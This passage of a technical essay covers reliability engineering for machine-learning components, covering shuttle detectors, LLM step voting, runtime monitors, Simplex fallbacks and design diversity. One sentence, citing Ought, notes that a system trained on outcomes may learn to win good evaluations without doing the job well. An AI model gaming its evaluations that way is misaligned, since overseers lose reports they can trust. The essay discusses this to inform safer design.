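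Suppose retraining reduces a detector's total misses from 86 to 60, but the new version misses 24 people whom the old one detected. If 18 of them are cyclists at the same junction, retraining has probably made the detector worse at detecting cyclists there. The team can find this problem only by comparing the two versions case by case.

Some of the changes may be random. The team can find out how many by retraining the old version on the old data with a different seed. If this also produces about 20 new misses, spread over the whole site, the ladder images are probably not responsible for most of the 24. The cluster of cyclists would still need an explanation. All 24 misses count against the new version, whatever caused them.

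A regression suite makes these comparisons routine. It contains encounters that no new version may miss, including every failure the team has investigated, and it limits new misses in each slice. The engineers must keep these encounters out of the training data. They also should not keep retraining just to get a version that passes. If each of ten versions has an independent 20 percent chance of passing by luck, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will pass. The chosen version therefore needs a further test on fresh encounters, with the whole camera channel running, before anyone decides whether to approve it for service.

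The team could now add images of cyclists and retrain again. If each round of retraining reduces misses for one group of people but increases them for another, it may be better to keep the shuttle away from that junction.

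## Narrowing the task given to the component

Keeping the shuttle away from the junction where its detector misses cyclists would remove a job that the detector does badly, although it would not improve the detector itself. Developers can also narrow a component's task by limiting its outputs to a fixed type or list, giving part of the job to conventional code, using a model only at design time to write code that they then verify, or splitting the job into small steps and checking each one. All of these make the component easier to test, but they usually reduce what the system can do.

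### Excluding conditions

If the shuttle does not run in night rain, it loses only 1 percent of its encounters, but the detector's miss rate falls from 0.00086 to 0.00036. The unchanged detector's chance of completing a test of 2,995 encounters without a miss rises from 8 percent to 34 percent.

Excluding dry nights as well would be a much worse trade, because the site would give up 500 encounters for every miss it avoided, compared with 20 in night rain. The staff who would have taken the shuttle would still need to cross the site. If they walked among forklifts in the dark, injuries could rise even as the shuttle's own record improved.

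The site could slow the shuttle in night rain instead of stopping it. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 3 metres to stop from 15 kilometres an hour, but only 0.6 metres from 5 kilometres an hour. The detector would then have longer to find each person. Engineers would have to measure the miss rate again at the lower speed, because a detection counts as a miss if it comes too late for the shuttle to brake.

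Either restriction works only if the shuttle can detect when it applies, and the National Academies warn that a learned component used to detect this will make its own errors.

### Limiting the outputs

The maintenance assistant writes free text, so it can invent a torque value or merge two procedures. Its developers could have it return the number of one procedure in the current register, or "none of these", and let a program display the approved text. The assistant could then no longer invent a value, but it could still choose the wrong procedure, and it could not answer a question that no single procedure covers. Without the "none of these" option, it would have to name a procedure even when none applies. Testing would also be easier, since a program can check a procedure number, while judging free text takes a person or another model.

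For the shuttle, the most useful output may be simpler than a labelled box. To brake in time, it needs a detector that reports whether something the size of a person is in its path, whatever it is. The car in the Tempe crash did not need a label to brake either, but its software kept changing the woman's label. With a detector trained for this simpler task, the shuttle might stop for a worker hidden behind a ladder, because the two together block the path. It would also stop for an empty cardboard box, so needless stops would increase.

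### Conventional code, and models that write it

When programmers can state a rule, it usually makes sense for code to apply it. The assistant's model could read "45 newton metres" from a scanned page, and a program could convert the value to other units and check it against the permitted range for that bolt. Engineers can test the conversion code thoroughly once, whereas a model doing the conversion might get it wrong at any time.

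A model can also write such a program at design time. Engineers then verify the program, and the model plays no part when the system runs, so its mistakes matter only if verification misses them. The strongest kind of verification is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification. Until recently, this took too much expert work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for inputs under 64 megabytes. They hold within a formal model of one type of processor and operating system.

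*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project at Google DeepMind on the code behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a proof checker accepted only proofs that matched the approved specification. Users have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of processor behavior that the proofs depend on. In both projects the AI wrote proofs for existing software, but the same checks would work on code that a model had written.

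Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification services, point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing these has become the main difficulty. Suppose the specification for the shuttle's ranging program requires it to brake whenever the measured distance falls below the stopping distance, calculated for a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. If wet leaves allow only 3, the verified program will brake more than a metre too late. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but has little confidence in the bare claim that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

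Formal verification cannot replace the detector. The National Academies note that it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car, and the same problem arises for an image of a person.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into steps as small as possible. In the puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models at the time could usually write out the whole solution for five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but failed with more.

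Meyerson and colleagues called a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each move. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other answer, then went on to the next move.

To work out how often this picks the right answer, assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same. Let p be the probability that a single call is right. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins:

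```
right answer wins:  p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w
wrong answer wins:  p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k)
```

The first sequence is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever the value of w. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a partner of this kind, so the odds of picking the right answer are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. As a probability, this is

```
chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
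```

With p = 0.99, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of no error in the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes only slightly more than four calls per step on average, because few votes are wrong. In the experiment, about one in 1,000 of GPT-4.1 mini's shorter replies was wrong, so a lead of three was enough, and the system made every move correctly. The formula assumes that errors in different calls are independent, which was not entirely true, since one step took 18 rounds of voting.

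Voting works well here because the steps are small. If each call had to make 1,000 moves and got each one right 99 percent of the time, it would produce a correct list about once in 23,000 attempts. The right answer would hardly ever appear twice, so it could not gain a lead in the vote.

When steps are small, discarding an answer also wastes little computation. Developers often use a program to repair badly formatted replies. Meyerson and colleagues instead discarded them, along with very long replies, because both suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10 percent of the time. There were too few of these long replies to affect the average error rate much, but discarding both kinds reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

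#### Which real jobs split this way

The puzzle is an unusually favourable case. The positions of the disks contain everything a call needs to know about earlier moves, and a program can compare two answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues also put the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. They describe automatically finding good ways to split a job as an open question. They also acknowledge that a programmer could write code to solve the puzzle, which would be the sensible choice for anyone who only wanted the solution.

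Copying the fields of 100,000 inspection forms into a database comes fairly close to these conditions. Someone has already defined the fields, each form stands alone, and two readings of a serial number either match or differ. Finding out why a pump vibrates is much harder to split, because engineers choose each measurement after seeing the last one, and a mistaken early theory can make the later steps look reasonable. Voting doesn't help the shuttle's detector, because it gives the same output every time it processes the same image.

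Many jobs combine simple steps with steps that require judgement. Suppose 15 of the maintenance assistant's 20 steps are simple look-ups, the other five require judgement, and each call is right 99 percent of the time. Voting on the look-ups with a lead of two makes them almost certain to be right, but the other five steps still limit the assistant to about 95 percent correct answers, compared with 82 percent without any voting. To do better, the developers would have to improve those five steps or give them to a person.

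### Supervising the steps as well as the result

Developers can also divide a task into steps when they train a system. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, an organisation that works on AI for reasoning, distinguishes between supervising outcomes, which means adjusting a system according to how good its results are, and supervising process, which means judging whether each step is the right thing to do. For example, developers can train a question-answering system on outcomes by rewarding highly rated answers, or on process by training separate modules to write search queries, select extracts and summarise them, using human examples or feedback for each module.

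The difference could matter for the maintenance assistant because technicians may rate a clear answer highly even if it comes from a superseded procedure, while someone reviewing the retrieval step would mark it wrong.

Ought gives two main reasons for supervising process. For some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, good data on outcomes are expensive or impossible to collect. A system trained on outcomes may also learn to get good evaluations without doing the job well. In judging reliability, Pan and colleagues similarly count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. By that standard, the system that gave the right figure for snow in Chicago without having the data would fail.

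The disadvantage, which Ought acknowledges, is that developers can almost always improve any single measure of performance by training the whole system together. Once they do, the parts soon stop making sense on their own. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones, which performed much worse.

Process supervision also requires somebody to break a long job into short steps that each make sense on their own. Meyerson and colleagues' later result is good evidence that a system can carry out a very long job reliably once it has such steps. But they used an existing model without training it on the steps, so their result is little evidence of whether process supervision produces better systems.

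### What gets lost at handoffs

Splitting a job also means that one step passes information to the next, and some of it may be lost. The shuttle's detector reports a person only if the score is at least 0.5. In 1,000 scenes where it reports nobody, the highest score might be 0.4 in 100 scenes and 0.01 in the other 900. If the scores are calibrated, about 40 + 9 = 49 of these scenes contain a person. The planner receives 1,000 identical empty lists, so it has to slow down in all of the scenes or in none. If it received the scores, it could slow down only in the 100 scenes that scored 0.4, which include about 40 of the 49 scenes with a person.

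Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a general result of this kind. However a group of agents divides a job, its decisions cannot be better on average than those of an ideal decision maker with the same information. When agents pass messages along a chain, the losses add up. If we score the final stated probabilities by logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for putting low probability on the right answer, the total loss is

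```
I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_L−1 | M_L)
```

Y is the correct answer, M₀ is the original information, and M₁ to M_L are the successive messages. Each term measures how much information about the answer is lost from one message to the next. No term can be negative, so later steps cannot recover that information without new input.

The researchers also tested chains of agents on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7 percent correctly on its own. When agents passed prose to one another, accuracy fell to 41.2 percent with two agents, 43.5 percent with three and 22.5 percent with five, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The test was very harsh because the later agents never saw the question and, in the three-agent chain, for example, the first agent had instructions not to answer it. Few developers would withhold the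 question, so the experiment shows how much damage a bad handoff can do, but not how much accuracy a typical pipeline loses.

On 50 of the questions, a chain of three agents did better with a more structured message, getting 75.2 percent right when it passed on a probability for each option and 58.1 percent when it passed on prose. Format was not the only difference, however, because giving the probabilities required the first agent to work out an answer while it could still see the question.

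According to Ao and colleagues, an extra step can raise the theoretical limit only if it brings in new information. Running a test or consulting an outside source may do this, but having a model reread its own work does not. In their experiments, a look-up tool raised accuracy on questions about fictional entities from 24.3 to 82.7 percent. On the ordinary questions, a single agent did no better with access to Wikipedia, probably because the model already contained most of the information it needed.

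The theorem is consistent with Meyerson and colleagues' success, even though their voting added no information about the disks. It compares a group of agents with an ideal decision maker, who would never make a wrong move in the puzzle. Real models make random mistakes, and voting removes many of them. Splitting a job can therefore help a real system even if some information is lost, as long as the benefit of the checks it allows outweighs the loss. In the puzzle, the positions of the disks included everything the later steps needed.

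Direct comparisons between teams and single agents have produced mixed results. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that teams of small models could beat much larger single models on tasks that rely on tools, even when the larger models had the same kind of access. The coordinating agent's ability mattered most. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations, giving both designs the same budget for generated text. They recommend the single agent as the default over this kind of team.

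Yang and Shi also describe an earlier rule of thumb that a team helps if a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45 percent of tasks and hurts if it succeeds on more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites evidence that the benefits of teams shrink as the underlying models improve. Some splits that help today will probably become unnecessary. Splits that let developers test or check a step may remain worthwhile for longer, since even a very good model can fail too often to meet a strict limit on failures.

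Handoffs can also lose restrictions. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents in some hierarchies completed more tasks as levels of delegation increased, but also violated their authorisation more often. A summary of a work order might easily leave out the instruction not to restart a pump. The maintenance assistant's developers can reduce this risk by sending every step the original question, the permissions, and each document's date and status in fixed fields, along with any summary.

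### Modular and end-to-end driving

Some companies, including Wayve and Tesla, have built driving systems around end-to-end models, in which one network converts sensor data into a planned path or driving commands and developers train it as a whole. In a modular system, the planner receives only the information that the interface was designed to carry. A list of bounding boxes can show that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb but not that the pedestrian is looking at a phone, and improving the detector or the planner will not remove that limit.

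The Tempe crash shows the harm a hand-designed interface can do. An end-to-end network would not have contained the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed. But it might have learned something equally harmful, which investigators could not have found by reading a log of labels and predicted paths.

Modular systems are also easier to test. If a single network controlled the whole shuttle, including its only brakes, the site would need about 3 million encounters to test it, instead of the 2,995 needed for the detector. Schreier and colleagues' simulated driving tests give some evidence that testing modules separately is informative, but they covered only one driving system, which was already modular.

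Defenders of modular design can also improve the interface instead of removing it. The detector could pass along low scores, the tracker could keep an object's history when its label changes, and the planner could receive several possible paths for each person.

Another option is to train the network as a whole but have it output boxes along the way, though this may lose some of the modular system's advantages. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with separate networks for representing the state of a game, predicting the next state and choosing moves. Because its developers trained these networks together, their internal states need not correspond to anything a person could interpret. Similarly, a driving network's planner may not use the boxes that the network outputs. Engineers can check this by deleting the box around a person and seeing whether the planned path changes.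 If it doesn't, they can infer little about how the vehicle will drive from the accuracy of the boxes.

Crash records do not show which design is safer, because companies' vehicles differ in their sensors, their maps and the roads they drive on as well as in their software. Ao and colleagues make the same point about agents, arguing that a fair comparison must give both designs the same information.

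An end-to-end model would probably add little to the shuttle, which travels at 15 kilometres an hour around a single site. It would help a car in city traffic more, because the car must respond to subtler behaviour. The car's designers could still keep a separate ranging sensor and a verified braking program, and give the network no way to override them.

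## Monitoring the component at run time and falling back

The shuttle's ranging program can brake regardless of what the detector reports, but it acts only when a person is already close. A runtime monitor can act earlier. It checks a component's inputs or outputs during operation and, if the component looks unreliable, switches the system to a fallback, which is a simpler or safer behaviour such as driving at walking pace.

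### What a monitor can check

| Question | Check on the shuttle | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system inside its operational design domain? | Light and rain sensors | A worker with a ladder on a sunny day |
| Is the input familiar? | Comparison of each image with the training images | An ordinary image that the detector gets wrong |
| Is the output plausible? | An alarm when a tracked person vanishes on open ground | A person the detector never reported |
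| Is the component confident? | An alarm when a score falls just short of the threshold | A confident mistake |

Plausibility checks are often the simplest to build. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes monitors that check for boxes of an odd size, objects that disappear and labels that flip. The label check would probably have raised an alarm in the Tempe car.

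In its guidance, the European aviation regulator also asks for monitoring of the model's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that monitors for this are still missing. It proposes discarding a landing system's estimate if the internal features that the estimate normally relies on are absent. This could catch an error even when the image looks normal and the model reports high confidence, provided that engineers have identified the right features.

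### Detecting that the system has left its domain

Suppose the shuttle must not run in night rain. With a perfect rain detector, it would fail to detect 36 people in 99,000 encounters, a rate of 0.00036. If the rain detector misses 10 percent of night rain, the shuttle has another 100 encounters in those conditions and fails to detect 1 person in 20, or 5 more people. This raises the overall rate to 41 in 99,100, or 0.00041.

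This small increase depends on the undetected rain being typical. If the rain detector is a second network using the same camera, both networks may do worst when drops cover the lens. If the miss rate in the undetected rain were 1 in 5, the overall miss rate would be 0.00057.

A conventional rain gauge does not share the camera's problems, but leaves or dust can block it. It then reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) compared methods that check each gauge against its neighbours. Existing methods worked well for single blocked gauges but poorly when a large group failed together, as might happen after a dust storm. If operators wait for several days of data, an alarm is more trustworthy, but a blocked gauge stays in use for longer. The shuttle's owners could add a second gauge, but if both were under the same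 tree, leaves could block them together.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves something new, and a novelty detector catches 95 percent of these but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary encounters. In 100,000 encounters it raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 percent of alarms are real.

That makes three alarms a day. This could be acceptable if the shuttle slowed down for a few seconds each time, but probably not if someone had to walk out and restart it. The false-alarm rate must also be per encounter, because at ten images a second, a rate of 1 percent per image would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

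#### Why learned features miss some novelties

Many novelty detectors use a network's learned features, the numbers it computes from an image before giving its answer. They measure how far these numbers are from those of the training images. But the National Academies explain that networks learn only the features their training task requires. If a new object differs from the familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, its features can still resemble those of the training images.

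Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as novel. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped. The detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one, was 0.537, and guessing would give 0.5. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that, for one broad class of training methods, detection must fail if the training objective is independent of the labels that define what is familiar.

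A related idea, the familiarity hypothesis, is that these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a half-hidden pedestrian may cause a false alarm, and a strange object next to an ordinary pedestrian may go unnoticed. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reduced such misses by also measuring what the familiar features leave unexplained. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) improved on earlier methods by recovering information that a classifier's small weights suppress.

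#### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, methods based on the model's confidence missed more than 60 percent of novel images on average. Larger models trained on more data did better, but no method tested on even the largest model's features fully separated familiar from novel images. Training one model to give low confidence on sample outliers helped it detect most kinds of new object, but cut its accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects in altered images.

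Benchmarks can also be wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "novel" images included a class the model had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss errors on familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated one on image benchmarks. When the novel images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in most tests, and it missed more when the images were altered or adversarial. It could miss a far larger share in use, where novel inputs are rarer. If 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and a classifier gets every novel input and 1 percent of familiar inputs wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches only 9 percent of the errors. Guérin and colleagues also found that the monitor that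 detects novelty best is not always the best at catching errors.

### Abstaining when unsure

A component abstains when it declines to answer and leaves the case to a person or a fallback. The share of cases it still answers is its coverage. Suppose the maintenance assistant's developers try several confidence thresholds on 1,000 logged questions:

| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
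|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 1% |

Referring the first 100 questions to a person removes 23 errors, and referring the next 200 removes 20 more. Referring the last 400 removes only four and does not lower the error rate, because the remaining errors have high confidence scores. A threshold of 0.90 therefore makes sense if people can handle 300 questions. If confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the error rate would stay at 5 percent at every threshold.

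A test on runway detection, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*, came uncomfortably close to that. The detector made errors on 20 percent of 2,212 synthetic images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, another checked simple image properties such as brightness, and a third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The published results imply these rates:

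| Monitor | Images accepted | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors but rejected 41 percent of all images. The researchers consider this loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. However, they judged every image separately, and a real landing system could wait for the next one.

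### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The maintenance assistant could use it to list procedures:

1. The developers set aside 999 logged questions that they did not use in training and for which they know the right procedure.
2. For each question, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right procedure. A high score means that the model did badly.
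3. They sort the scores. To include the right procedure 99 percent of the time, they take the 990th smallest score as the threshold. In general, with n questions and a permitted miss rate of α, they take score number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, the assistant lists every procedure whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.93, the assistant lists every procedure with a probability of at least 0.07. When the model gives three procedures probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.02, the list contains the first two. The developers could have the assistant answer only when the list contains exactly one procedure, and otherwise refer the question to a person.

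The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 old questions and the new one is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. It has a 99 percent chance of ranking among the lowest 990, in which case the list contains the right procedure. The model's probabilities do not have to be calibrated, though a poor model will produce long lists.

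The 99 percent is an average over all questions. If half the lists contain a single procedure, up to 2 percent of those could be wrong, which matters if the assistant answers only in those cases.

Exchangeability fails when the new questions differ systematically from the old ones. Suppose the lists contain the right procedure for 99.8 percent of questions about unchanged procedures but only 60 percent of questions about recently revised ones. If 2 percent of questions concern revised procedures, the overall figure is 99 percent. If a major revision raises that share to 20 percent, the overall figure falls to 92 percent. The lists might stay the same length, so technicians may have no warning. For the shuttle, images from one encounter are too similar to count as separate examples, so engineers should calibrate on whole encounters.

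The National Academies stress that calibration must match conditions after deployment. Developers can keep adjusting the calibration if the right answers become available quickly. A car can compare its prediction of a pedestrian's path with the actual path within seconds, but checking whether the assistant chose the right procedure may require an expert.

### Judging monitors by what the system does

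A monitor can get a high detection score without being useful. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors that predict when a learned driving planner will go wrong. For heading errors, a predictor that used only whether the car had a command to turn reached an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, where a warning would matter most, every monitor performed close to chance.

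*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot controller, recommends measuring false alarms, misses and how much usable time each warning leaves. Testing what the system does with a warning is also useful. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares driving monitors in two encounters where the car's actions affect what happens next. When animals crossed the road, a monitor based on safe-distance rules requested braking, but the car's software kept the original plan because it had a higher score. Later braking did not prevent the collisions. A monitor based on the model's uncertainty never triggered. The paper's own system, which could enforce a stop, avoided the animals. With a pedestrian in the lane, the safe-distance monitor also prevented a collision, but the uncertainty monitor did not. Two selected encounters cannot establish which monitor is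 best, but the first shows that a correct warning may not prevent a collision if other software can overrule it.

*Dual Stress* (2026) tests a monitor for a navigation system by braking the vehicle whenever the monitor raises an alarm. This prevented all but three of the crashes in the test. The researchers had not yet compared this with the same braking at times without an alarm, which may also reduce crashes.

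### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, gives a monitor the authority to take control away from a learned component. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which may be learned and needs no safety guarantee;
- a simpler, verified controller that can keep the system safe or bring it to a stop;
- a decision module that switches to the verified controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover.

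The verified controller does not have to do everything the learned one does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

The shuttle's ranging program could serve as the decision module for a learned planner. For a person standing still in the shuttle's path, it should switch to braking if

```
d − v × T < v × t + v² / (2a)
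```

Here d is the distance to the person, v the highest speed the shuttle can reach before the next check, T the time until that check, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. At 15 kilometres an hour, with a check every 0.1 seconds, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle must switch when the person is 3.4 metres away. Wet leaves or a person walking towards the shuttle would require a larger margin.

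For more complicated systems, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes three ways to set the switching condition. Engineers can calculate the region of attraction, the set of states from which the verified controller is certain to return the system to a stable state. They can also predict which states the system might reach next, though this may take too much computation. If they cannot write adequate equations for the system, they can impose simple limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The condition also determines how useful the learned controller is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) points out that an overcautious estimate of the region forces needless switches. Its method enlarges the usable region by choosing between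 several verified controllers.

#### Trials on aircraft and robots

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) describes an aviation demonstration in which a learned component estimated the position of the taxiway's centre line from camera images to guide an aircraft's steering. Several monitors, built with conventional algorithms, had to keep the aircraft on the taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily on the runway. The project's page on Assured Autonomy reports that when engineers simulated a defect in the learned component, the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is evidence that switching to a fallback can work, but a single simulated defect gives little indication of how often it would work in service.

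Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a balancing pendulum and a small rover and report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned controller. Jäger and colleagues injected faults into a path-following robot, which remained safe. They also used Simplex to protect a robot whose controller had learned by imitation.

### Where falling back fails

#### No safe fallback exists

Stopping is a good fallback for a slow shuttle on a private site. But an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and one that stops on a runway may block another. A robot that stops halfway through a task may leave a load hanging.

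Collins Aerospace also asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They often can for steering, because physics describes how a vehicle moves. Doing so is much harder for vision, where there may be no conventional program that recognises a runway or a pedestrian. The shuttle avoids the problem because its backup only has to measure distance.

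A person can sometimes be the fallback. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which either the software or a pilot could start an emergency manoeuvre. However, a pilot needs time to understand the situation, and a person may not be paying attention, as when the operator in Tempe was not watching the road. The maintenance assistant can refer a question to a supervisor during the day, but on a night shift it may have nobody to ask. It then needs another safe response, such as refusing to release the machine until morning.

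Fallbacks can also be less drastic than stopping. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle unsure of an object at night could turn up its headlights, and that it should give a wide margin to anything unfamiliar that might move. The shuttle might first slow to walking pace in response to a novelty alarm, and stop only if the alarm persists.

#### The switch comes too late

Waiting for several suspicious images reduces false alarms but takes time. If the shuttle's monitor needs five images at ten a second, the shuttle travels about 2 metres before the monitor reacts. A person who steps out 4 metres ahead is then about 2 metres away, and the shuttle needs 3 metres to stop. The switching condition therefore has to include the monitor's delay in the reaction time.

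Switching back to the learned planner too early also causes trouble. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. The shuttle could wait until the path has been clear for several seconds before returning control to the planner.

#### The monitor shares the component's blind spot

The runway study also tested two of its monitors on corrupted images. With the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 percent of images. The monitor that used the detector's internal values caught only 6 percent of these errors, because the noise affected those values too. The monitor that checked simple image properties caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image.

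According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), running several copies of a learned component does not protect a system from faults the copies share, while components that use different algorithms or sensors share fewer faults. Engineers can measure how much a detector and its monitor overlap by replaying the detector's known misses through the monitor. If the shuttle's monitor catches 95 percent of artificially blurred images but only 6 of the detector's 60 logged misses, engineers should use the second figure to estimate how many people it will protect.

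## Combining component guarantees into a claim about the system

A monitor adds little protection if it misses the same people as the detector, and a second braking channel adds little if it fails in the same encounters as the first. The shuttle's error budget allows each of its two channels to fail once in 1,000 encounters, which meets the target of 1 missed stop in 1,000,000 only if the channels fail independently.

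### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components together because they share a cause. Mud from a puddle could cover both the shuttle's camera and its ranging sensor, and a fault in a shared power supply could switch both off. Suppose 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, and the rest are independent:

```
shared causes:        0.05 × 0.001      = 50 in 1,000,000
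independent causes:   (0.95 × 0.001)²   ≈  1 in 1,000,000
```

The shuttle then misses about 51 stops in 1,000,000 encounters, or five a year instead of one every ten years. A third channel exposed to the same causes would only reduce the 51 to 50. Making both channels twice as reliable would halve the total, whereas it would cut the total to a quarter if all failures were independent. Meeting the target this way would require each channel to fail no more than about once in 50,000 encounters. Removing the shared causes would probably be cheaper, for example by mounting the two sensors far apart and giving each its own power supply.

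It is hard to show that the shared fraction is small. Suppose the detector misses 60 people in a year and the ranging channel detects all 60. By the zero-failure bound, the ranging channel could still miss almost 5 percent of the people the detector misses. If the two failed independently, that figure would be 1 in 1,000, and demonstrating it would take 2,995 detector misses, or about 50 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high.

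### Design diversity

To avoid shared faults, engineers use design diversity, in which separate teams build versions of the same component, sometimes by different methods. In N-version programming, several versions of a program process the same input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on one million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, while the paper's test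 statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126.

Many of the shared faults were subtle. For example, more than one student considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those tests. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much more.

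#### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why versions can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input x. If we pick two versions at random, then

```
P(both fail) = average of θ(x)²
             = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)
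```

The first term in the second line is the result for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be if failures were independent.

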